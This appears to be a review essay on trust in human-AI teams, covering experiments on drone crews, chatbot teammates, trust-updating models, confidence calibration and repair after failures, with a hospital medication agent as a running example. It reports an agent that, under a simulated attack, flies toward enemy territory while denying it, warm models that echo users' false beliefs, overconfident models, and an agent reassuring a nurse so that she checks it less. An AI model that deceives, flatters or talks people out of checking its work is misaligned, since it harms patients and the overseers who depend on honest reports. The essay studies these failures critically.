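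The researchers sorted the teams into low, medium and high performers, and they report that low performers trusted the agent less. The evidence for this is thin. Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.715), and the claim about the agent is based on one question about whether participants would tell the pilot about mistakes they had made. Low performers averaged 3.31 out of 5, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79. If trust in the agent improved performance, the high performers should have scored highest.

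With 25 questions and three groups, there are 75 possible comparisons, about four of which would look significant by chance. McNeese and colleagues found differences on six questions, five of which concerned the two people's trust in each other. For instance, low performers were much more likely than high performers to wish for a good way to keep an eye on their human teammate (4.00 versus 2.50). Trust between the people may therefore have had more to do with performance than trust in the agent did.

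Even a clear difference would not show that low trust caused poor performance. By the first survey, participants had already flown four missions and had some idea of how well they were doing. The researchers had also planted failures in the missions, making displays break down and the agent misunderstand messages. A team that coped badly with these failures would perform worse and have more reason to doubt its pilot. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to change trust before the first mission, for example by telling some teams that the pilot had an excellent record and others that it had a mediocre one.

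Average trust in the agent fell from 4.09 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth, and trust in the team fell from 3.24 to 2.35. In the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, a simulated cyberattack made the agent fly towards enemy territory while denying that it was doing so. Only 41 per cent of teams dealt with the attack successfully. Participants filled in the second survey soon afterwards, so some of the lost trust may have been a sensible response to an agent that had just misreported where it was going.

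The experiment had no all-human teams, so it can't show whether the navigator and photographer would have trusted each other more if they had thought their pilot was a person.

### Pairs and trios with a supposed AI

Georganta and Ulfert compared teams with and without an AI member. In their first experiment, 247 pairs of students planned a fitness app by text chat. One student was the designer and the other the software developer, and each had information the other needed. In some pairs, the designer believed the developer was an AI, but all the developers were students. They had all practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot, such as sticking to the facts and avoiding emotion. Differences in the designers' trust should therefore come mainly from what they believed about their partner.

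The second experiment added a marketing expert, making 106 teams of three. Again, some teams believed that the developer was an AI.

| Average rating by the developer's teammates | Pairs with "AI" | Human pairs | Trios with "AI" | Human trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the developer | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust in the developer | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Identification with the team | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.28 |

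Cognitive trust is confidence in someone's competence and reliability, while affective trust comes from closeness and emotional bonds. In the table, only cognitive trust and identification differ significantly, and only between the two kinds of pair. Designers in pairs also judged the supposed AI to be less trustworthy. Their trust in the team was slightly lower with an AI (3.80 compared with 4.00), but this could be due to chance. Team trust did not differ significantly in the trios either.

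Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a person alone with an AI finds it hard to feel part of a group. The supposed AI lowered identification scores only in pairs, which supports this. A ward agent that works with several nurses might therefore harm trust less than one that works with a single nurse at night.

However, the contrast between pairs and trios is weaker than it looks. It comes from two separate experiments, and I estimate from the published averages that the difference between their results on cognitive trust could be due to chance. The gap in affective trust was actually larger in trios than in pairs, but was not significant in either.

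The students who played the AI also trusted their partners less than other developers did (3.57 compared with 3.85). Doubts about machines can't easily explain this, because these students knew their partners were people. Perhaps the designers wrote less warmly because they thought they were writing to a machine, and the students noticed. A colleague reading the same chat might take offence at a curt message, even though a real AI agent would not.

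*My Colleague Is an AI!* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) found a different pattern when 127 people imagined a new teammate. Those who imagined an AI expected it to be less trustworthy and had less affective trust in it than those who imagined a person, but their cognitive trust was no lower. In the pairs that worked together, cognitive trust was lower but affective trust was not. People may presume an AI is competent until they work with it, then judge it by a higher standard than they would a person. The pairs with a supposed AI performed as well as the others, so its work gave the designers little reason to think less of it.

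It is doubtful whether the trios had formed team trust in the full sense, which requires members to share it. The designer and the marketing expert in each trio gave similar ratings, but largely because nearly everyone gave high ratings. Only about 11 per cent of the variation in team trust was between teams, and that could be due to chance. Two members of the same trio therefore agreed only slightly more than two people from different trios. Strangers who chat for less than an hour may not have time to develop a common view of their team.

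Team trust was also only weakly related to performance. Across teams with and without a supposed AI, the correlation was 0.10 in the pairs and 0.06 in the trios, and neither was significant. Both experiments included enough teams for these results to make a true correlation of 0.30, the average for human teams, unlikely. The weak correlations may be due to the task, in which teams' scores varied little and nobody had to rely on a teammate for long.

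### Replacing a player with a better one

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, used a real computer player instead of a person posing as one. They had 110 pairs play a video game that involved gathering ingredients for a recipe. Two pairs played side by side as a "firm" and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six one-minute rounds, the researchers replaced one player in some pairs with the game's built-in AI, and everyone played six more.

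In a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review, Kogut said that the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round when playing alone, compared with 6.4 for people. If individual scores simply added up, replacing an average player with the AI would raise a pair's output by about 9 per cent. Instead, pairs with an AI collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than pairs that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

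Much of the early loss seems to have come from poor coordination. According to Columbia Business School, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and collided more often. Pairs with low or medium skill lost the most, while highly skilled pairs did not suffer. Neighbouring pairs that had kept both human members also did worse in the first round, and Kogut said they accounted for as much of the firm's loss as the pairs with the AI did. A hospital that looked only at the ward where it introduced an agent could miss a similar loss on a neighbouring ward.

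Any change of partner can disrupt a pair that has learned to play together. Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut therefore planned to give some teams a new human player as a comparison (*Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, 2019). When Harvard Business Review asked whether disruption alone could explain the loss, Kogut replied that only the AI's arrival had also disrupted the neighbouring pair. He did not say how much a new human player had reduced the results of the pair that received one, which matters more for judging the AI itself.

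Participants in the experiment answered questions about trust and effort after the sixth and twelfth rounds, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that introducing the AI reduced both team trust and individual effort. Because they assigned the AI at random, this is much better evidence than a correlation that an AI member can lower team trust. Participants also preferred their human partners, by 84 per cent, although a better player could earn the whole team a larger bonus.

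It is weaker evidence that lower trust harmed performance. The final survey came after all six rounds with the AI, so participants may have lost trust because the early rounds went badly. By then, the pairs with an AI were collecting as many ingredients as the others. Performance can apparently recover while trust stays low, at least in a one-minute game that requires little more than quick reactions and staying out of each other's way.

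The AI was also a game character that could not explain its plans or answer questions. A current AI agent can do both, which might make it easier to coordinate with. But it could also join the team's conversation, which creates a different problem.

### When the AI does most of the talking

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) examined how a chatbot affects conversation between people. Thirty-three groups had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and a chatbot playing a third. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, the chatbot talked the most in all 16 groups but contributed less new information than the students did.

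The researchers scored how much each student's messages took up what teammates had said. Students in groups with a chatbot averaged 0.065, about a third less than the 0.098 in all-student groups. Their messages also had less influence on what others wrote (0.068 versus 0.099). They felt that voice and influence were less equally shared, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging, although this last result was borderline once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

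These differences did not grow during the conversation. The researchers concluded that the harm was immediate, which would make it different from the drone teams' gradual loss of trust. But 18 minutes is a short time for any change to develop.

Part of the difference may come from having fewer human teammates rather than from the AI. Students in all-student groups had two other students to respond to, while those in groups with a chatbot had only one. Adding a chatbot to groups of three students would keep the number of people the same, and including pairs of students without a chatbot would show the effect of having fewer people.

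Students felt less valued in groups where the chatbot took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52 across 16 groups). In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the teamwork consultant Graffius (2026) points out that the researchers didn't vary how much the chatbot talked, so they can't tell whether its talking caused the feeling. The chatbot might instead have filled silences in groups where the students were already getting on badly. Graffius also objects to generalizing from one talkative chatbot running on a small model.

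The experiment's reported results concern belonging and status, which are related to trust but differ from it. A nurse may feel that nobody listens to her in meetings and still trust her colleagues to give the right drug. The lower responsiveness could still affect trust over time, because people judge a colleague's reliability partly by how he responds to what they tell him.

Other experiments suggest that people interact differently when an AI joins them. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, found that AI teammates often dominated group decisions. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people in human-AI teams spoke less often and more briefly than people in all-human teams, and the AI spoke more than its human teammates. The researchers think reduced communication may have contributed to lower performance. *Cognitive Spillover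 in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to an AI changed the language people used with one another, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were.

An AI's role may affect how a team develops over several weeks. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 student teams work with an AI teammate in weekly sessions. In nine teams, the AI challenged ideas when members agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had ignored. The researchers limited the AI to about 30 per cent of messages so that it would not crowd out the students.

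Teams with the supportive AI at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but higher by the end. Even so, the students found the supportive AI less helpful throughout. A hospital that asked nurses only whether an agent was useful could therefore remove one that was helping them work together.

This experiment had no all-human teams for comparison, so it does not show that the negative effect found in the 18-minute chats wears off. Its collaboration rating also came from only three questions, such as whether members built on one another's ideas, and the answers were only modestly consistent. The researchers asked students about their trust in AI once, before the sessions began. Students' ratings of the AI's helpfulness depended more on what it did each week than on this earlier trust.

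### Gains in experiments that left trust out

Two large field experiments found clear benefits from working with AI. In one, Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), more than 2,000 people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The first version of the paper reported that people working with an AI were 60 per cent more productive per worker and wrote better text, although human pairs produced better images. If a human pair counts as two workers, human-AI pairs still made fewer advertisements than human pairs.

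People working with an AI also sent fewer social messages. Ju and Aral reason that an AI partner needs no rapport, emotional support or help in settling conflicts, so people can spend more of their time on the task. This helps when the only partner is an AI, but sending fewer social messages could harm a mixed team, where the human colleagues still need those things. The experiment could not show this, because each of its AI teams had only one person. Its main results concern communication, productivity and the quality of the advertisements, not trust.

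The other experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, did include teams of two people with an AI. The published paper analyses 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (776 in an earlier working paper). In a one-day workshop in 2024, they developed product ideas for their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent experts judged the ideas without knowing who had produced them or how.

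| How people worked | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

The experiment provides good evidence that AI helps someone working alone, but only weak evidence that it improves the work of an existing pair. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

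Participants reported their emotions before and after the task, and those who used AI reported a more positive change in enthusiasm, energy and excitement. The paper's listed outcomes do not include trust in the AI, in the other person or in the team. Enthusiasm is a poor substitute for a measure of trust, because someone can enjoy a day with a new tool and still end it less willing to depend on the colleague who used it with them.

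These results are compatible with the losses of trust in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' video-game experiment. That experiment replaced a human teammate with an AI, whereas Procter & Gamble's pairs kept both members and gained a tool. The tasks also differed in the coordination they required. A pair can discuss an idea for an hour and discard the AI's bad suggestions, but players in a one-minute game have to anticipate what their partner will do next.

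One person with AI did almost as well as two people with AI, which may tempt companies to drop the second person. They might lose little when the work is coming up with product ideas. On a hospital ward, removing the pharmacist would save a salary and perhaps leave the average quality of medication plans unchanged, but the pharmacist used to stop nine in ten wrong plans, and nobody would be there to catch them.

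## What raises, lowers and corrects trust

A nurse's trust in the medication agent changes as she sees how its suggestions turn out. It also changes with the agent's manner, such as a confident tone or a prompt apology, which may be unrelated to how often it is right.

### How trust follows the record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a tally of successes and failures. For someone who starts with no opinion, expected trust on a scale from 0 to 1 is

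(1 + w × successes) / (2 + w × successes + v × failures)

Here w is the weight she gives each success and v is the weight she gives each failure. The formula gives 0.5 before she has seen any results. The Beta model is named after the beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain quantities between 0 and 1, because the formula is the mean of that distribution.

Suppose the agent gets nine doses right and one wrong. If a nurse gives successes and failures equal weight, her trust in the agent is 10/12, or 0.83. If she gives a failure three times the weight of a success, her trust is 10/14, or 0.71. She under-trusts the agent in both cases, because its true success rate is 0.9. More experience will fully correct this only if she weights successes and failures equally.

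| Doses seen | Equal weights | Failures weigh three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 90 right, 10 wrong | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 900 right, 100 wrong | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the shortfall comes from her having started without an opinion, and it fades. With the heavier weight on failures, her trust settles at 0.75 however long she works with the agent. (All this assumes that 0.9 is the right level of trust in an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time. People filling in a trust scale may not use it that way.)

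Mayer and colleagues' model treats the stakes as part of the risk a person perceives in a situation, separate from trust in the agent. A nurse might weigh an agent's errors more heavily than its successes when deciding how far to trust it, because one wrong insulin dose can do more harm than nine right ones do good. If she also counts that harm when she judges the risk, she counts it twice. She will think the agent errs more often than it does, and also demand more of it because errors are serious.

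Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Most failures moved trust more than successes did. The model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, but its accuracy was helped by learning from each person's first ten ratings and receiving a new one every ten trials. The model did not suit some people whose trust swung up and down, or four who reported very low trust almost throughout. A good record by the drones would probably not have won those four over.

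The model assumes that people see at once whether the machine succeeded and that its reliability never changes, but neither is true on a ward. The nurse's tally includes only the errors that somebody catches, and the hospital may replace the AI model behind the agent. If an update leaves the agent right only 60 times in the next 100, the trust of the nurse with equal weights who has seen 1,000 doses falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. She would do better to start a new tally after each update, but somebody has to tell her when one happens.

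The order of events doesn't affect the formula's result either, so one failure in ten leaves the same trust whether it came first or last. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* cites recent studies of AI advice in which order did matter, so the formula is probably too simple even where its other assumptions hold.

### Why high expectations lead to a fall

In the model, a person's initial expectations count as results they have already seen. After an enthusiastic briefing, a nurse might start with trust of 0.98, as if she had seen the agent succeed 49 times out of 50. A colleague who missed the briefing starts at 0.50. Both give failures triple weight, and both then see the agent get 90 doses right and 10 wrong. His trust rises to 0.75, while hers falls to 0.82 because she started with more trust than the agent's record could support, even though its performance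 has not worsened.

A failure also lowers trust more when trust is high. If two nurses each have a tally of ten, one with trust at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, a failure that counts three times lowers the first nurse's trust by 0.21 and the second's by 0.12.

People seem to start with high expectations of machines, at least for some tasks. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had 113 people watch a person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint pattern. The same rules generated both sets of choices, yet participants rated the robot as more confident (54 out of 100, compared with 46 for the person) and more trustworthy. The gap in confidence shrank as they watched. When the task was to recognise emotions in faces, there was no overall gap.

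In a further experiment, Colombatto and Fleming set participants' expectations by first showing them one algorithm that got 79 per cent of its choices right and another that got 54 per cent. Participants then watched both perform at 65 per cent, without being told which choices were correct, and still thought the one that had done better earlier was more confident (59 compared with 55) and more trustworthy. A good first month with an agent could similarly lead nurses to see it more favourably after an update has made it worse.

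The expectation that machines will be nearly perfect may also partly explain why Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake.

### Whether an AI's manner tracks its reliability

Stated confidence would be the most useful signal if it were accurate, because the nurse could follow the agent when its confidence was high and check when it was low, but it is often inaccurate. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes*, a news report on several studies, reports calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 75.4 per cent of the time, with a gap of 12 points. Kimi K2 was right 23.3 per cent of the time, with a gap of 73 points, so its stated confidence averaged about 96 per cent if it was consistently overconfident.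 The weakest models were the most overconfident, so their users got the least warning of errors. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a hospital would have to measure calibration error for its own agent.

People also infer how confident an AI is when it doesn't say, and this inference affects what they do. In another of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, 52 people made a choice, received advice and could then change their minds. They switched more often after advice from an algorithm than after advice from a person, although both advisers were equally accurate.

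Speed of reply is a poor guide to the quality of an answer, and people interpret it inconsistently. Colombatto and Fleming's participants took a faster choice as a sign of greater confidence, which makes sense for people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure. But Tan and Nov found something like the reverse when 240 people used a chatbot that replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. According to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* (2026), those who waited longer judged the answers more carefully considered, and Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* adds that they also found them more useful. The tasks may explain the difference, because a quick choice between two pictures looks decisive but a quick answer to a complicated question looks careless. Tan and Nov set the delays themselves, so the delays carried no information about quality.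 On a ward, a slow reply could mean that the agent has done more work, that the case is hard or that the server is busy.

Training a language model to sound warmer can make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five language models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. When users said they were sad, the difference grew to 11.9 points. Two models retrained to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not cause the extra errors. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, with one exception, so a hospital that checked only those scores would miss the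 problem.

That study tested the models' answers, not people's trust in them. Bailey's (2025) doctoral thesis on human-AI teams, *Human or Machine?*, examines trust. Humanlike features could raise people's trust in an AI teammate, depending on how reliable it was, and Bailey warns that they invite over-trust when it is unreliable. Social misalignment mattered more than social alignment, lowering both trust and performance. Ibrahim and colleagues compared versions of the same model, so their findings don't show that a friendly agent is worse than a brusque one from another developer. But a hospital should retest an agent after making it friendlier.

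An agent's agreement is informative only if the agent reached its answer independently. Suppose a nurse answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 70 patients in 100, and an agent with unrelated errors does so for 80. When they agree, they are right about 90 per cent of the time. If the agent simply adopts her answer, they always agree but are right only 70 per cent of the time. She might still record each agreement in her tally as a success, and so come to trust the agent most when its answers give her the least information. The warm models were especially prone to adopting users' answers. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. A nurse can partly protect herself by asking for the agent's view before revealing her own.

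There is some evidence that an agreeable AI can harm joint work. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2026) had 1,258 people make advertisements with AI agents prompted to show different personalities. Conscientious people produced worse advertisements with agreeable agents. Ju and Aral suspect that these agents carried out people's ideas without questioning them, but a difference in pushback can't explain much of the result, because agreeable agents working with conscientious people pushed back in 0.3 per cent of messages and less agreeable agents in 0.4 per cent.

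It is reasonable to trust a teammate somewhat less for leaving out information or writing vaguely, but how much these faults lower trust is uncertain. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025), 126 people planned and wrote astronomy articles with a partner introduced as either an AI or a person. The partner left out something important at one point and wrote something vague at another, such as "You should know what I mean." The results section reports that vagueness lowered trust slightly more than omission did, particularly with an AI partner, although the abstract stresses the harm from omissions. Participants rated their trust only once, after both problems, so it is hard to see how the rating could separate the two effects.

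A complete loss of contact has a clearer effect on trust. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, sent 22 people to search a mock fire scene, each with two robots. For half of them, the robots stopped responding for three minutes, and these participants trusted the robots less at the end than the others did. They also rated the robots lower on integrity, even though a message on their tablets had mentioned a possible communications problem. The loss of contact justified less trust in the robots' availability, but it was not evidence about their integrity.

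On a ward, an omission that nobody notices costs the agent no trust at all, however dangerous it is.

### Repairing trust after a failure

An apology can raise trust without any new evidence that the machine has improved. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust in a robot started at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered some material and displayed a happy face, then dropped to 57.0 after a failed delivery. When the robot apologised with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6. The robot had completed no task since the failure, so under the tally model, trust should not have recovered. Part of the recovery may reflect the passage of time.

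Regaining trust through results takes much longer. A nurse who gives failures triple weight and has seen nine right doses has trust of 0.91. One wrong dose lowers it to 0.71, and she then needs to see 30 right doses in a row before it returns to 0.91. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time would achieve that run only about 4 per cent of the time. The agent's designers may therefore be tempted to rely on an apology instead.

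Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if it would change with the agent's ability. The usual responses to a failure may or may not meet this condition, depending on what they are based on.

| Response | Restores warranted trust if | Restores only trust if |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | It comes with a correction the nurse can check | The agent would use the same words whether or not anything had changed |
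| Explanation | It is true and helps her predict the next failure | It merely sounds plausible |
| Denial | The agent was right after all | The agent was wrong and she believes the denial |
| Promise | Later results bear it out | Nobody has changed anything in the agent |

A good explanation may lower a clinician's trust in an agent in some cases and restore it in others. If she learns that the agent made a mistake because it had not received last night's blood results, she can keep accepting its doses for stable patients and check the doses for patients with new results.

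Findings on how well these responses work are mixed, and no response came out best. Webb and Hunt summarise a review in which apologies worked better soon after the failure, explanations worked less well when the failure was severe, and promises had no consistent effect of their own. Most such comparisons measure whether trust went up, but an increase is not a success if the machine does not warrant it.

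Trust also depends on what kind of failure people think they have seen. According to Chen and colleagues, people usually keep relying on a capable partner who sometimes makes mistakes, but quickly withdraw when they infer deception. This fits the finding that neither an apology nor a denial restored trust in an unethical AI teammate. A false denial is therefore risky, because it can turn an ordinary mistake into a deception.

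### Remedies that help people choose

A remedy helps people choose which advice to follow if it widens the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If it raises or lowers both rates by the same amount, it only changes how much advice they accept overall. A banner warning that the agent makes mistakes could easily just lower both rates equally.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested displays of the AI's confidence. Earlier sections give figures from experiments on other remedies.

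| Remedy | Result | Effect on selection |
|---|---|---|
| Showing which words influenced the AI (Schemmer and colleagues) | People followed 39% of useful corrections instead of 30%, and 31% of wrong advice instead of 28% | Small improvement |
| Confidence labels (Fregosi and colleagues) | Accuracy rose 20 points when the labels matched the AI's correctness, 2 points when they did not | Depends on the labels |
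| Diagnosing before seeing the AI's analysis (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) | Doctors scored 82% instead of 85%, which could be chance | None shown |
| Rewards and feedback together (Shaw and Nave) | People followed 58% of wrong answers instead of 80%, and slightly more correct ones | Clear improvement |
| Twenty hours of training on language models | Physicians still scored 14 points lower with faulty advice | Unknown, as all had the training |

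The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the remedies in the table. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes the same difficulty across the field, citing a large survey of attempts to calibrate trust.

Explanations are less dependable than their popularity suggests. Even when shown the influential words, Schemmer and colleagues' participants were still far from good at telling correct advice from wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude from other research that explanations do not reliably help users see when a system will fail. Fregosi and colleagues mention that a persuasive explanation can make wrong advice look right, and that a confused one can put people off correct advice.

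In the study of confidence labels, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label was accurate, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and on seven it was reversed. Across these 15 puzzles the labels were little better than chance, but people still responded to them. Much of the lost benefit seems to have come from low-confidence labels on correct advice, because people who had first answered wrongly rejected most of that advice.

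So a confidence display gives users only as much information as its labels contain, which may be none. The experiment cannot show whether realistic labels, which are right more often than not but far from always, would be better than no labels, because participants never saw advice without one.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer did not improve the doctors' scores, and everyone in the puzzle experiment answered first, yet the labels still misled them. Answering first ought to help, because it gives people a judgement of their own to compare with the AI's. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, report that handing thinking over to an AI makes people worse at judging how confident they should be. But people can also become attached to an answer once they have given it, and then they accept less of the AI's advice, good or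 bad. The agent may also repeat an answer it has seen, so a nurse who wants an independent second opinion should write her dose down where the agent cannot read it.

Shaw and Nave combined rewards with feedback. Feedback is easier to imagine in a hospital, where a weekly list of the agent's suggestions that turned out to be wrong would give nurses the results missing from their tallies.

Webb and Hunt recommend, but do not test, training teams before a mission in what a robot can do and where it is likely to fail. What the training covers probably matters more than how long it lasts. Webb and Hunt cite research in which advance information could change how trustworthy people found a chatbot, but a briefing that only does this makes people more or less willing to accept the agent overall. Telling nurses that the agent is unreliable for patients whose kidney function has changed since its last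 data update would help them choose when to rely on it. Teams can also agree in advance who checks what.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for sufficient trust, not maximal trust. They call this "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough. The amount of trust a team needs depends on the task and can change during a mission. If trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or give the robot less autonomy so that less trust is needed. A slow rover mapping an empty building might run by itself, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians should be under closer human control. If people trust a robot more than its abilities justify, a timely warning about its limits can lower their trust.

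For the ward, this might mean letting the agent handle routine refills alone and requiring a pharmacist's approval for every insulin dose. Nobody would then have to persuade the nurse to trust the agent with insulin, and she would not need to know its exact accuracy. If the ward checks any kind of dose that the agent gets wrong more than twice in 100, it makes no difference whether she thinks the agent makes five errors in 100 or ten. Exact calibration is not always best, since low trust can protect someone who overlooks how much of the AI's evidence is the same as her own.

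One weakness of the proposal is that people can trust a robot enough to cooperate with it even when it doesn't deserve that trust. If a delivery task requires trust of 60, the apologetic robot regained enough trust to qualify as soon as it showed a sad face. The threshold therefore needs to apply to the robot's measured reliability as well as to people's trust in it.

In Webb and Hunt's outline, a robot would estimate how much its teammates trust it from signs such as closer monitoring, more frequent overrides or fewer delegated tasks, and could try to repair that trust if it fell. But a nurse may be checking an agent's doses more often because it has started making more mistakes. If the agent responded by reassuring her, it would undermine the checks that protect her patients. It would be safer to alert someone who could review the agent's recent doses before anyone tries to change the nurse's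 mind.
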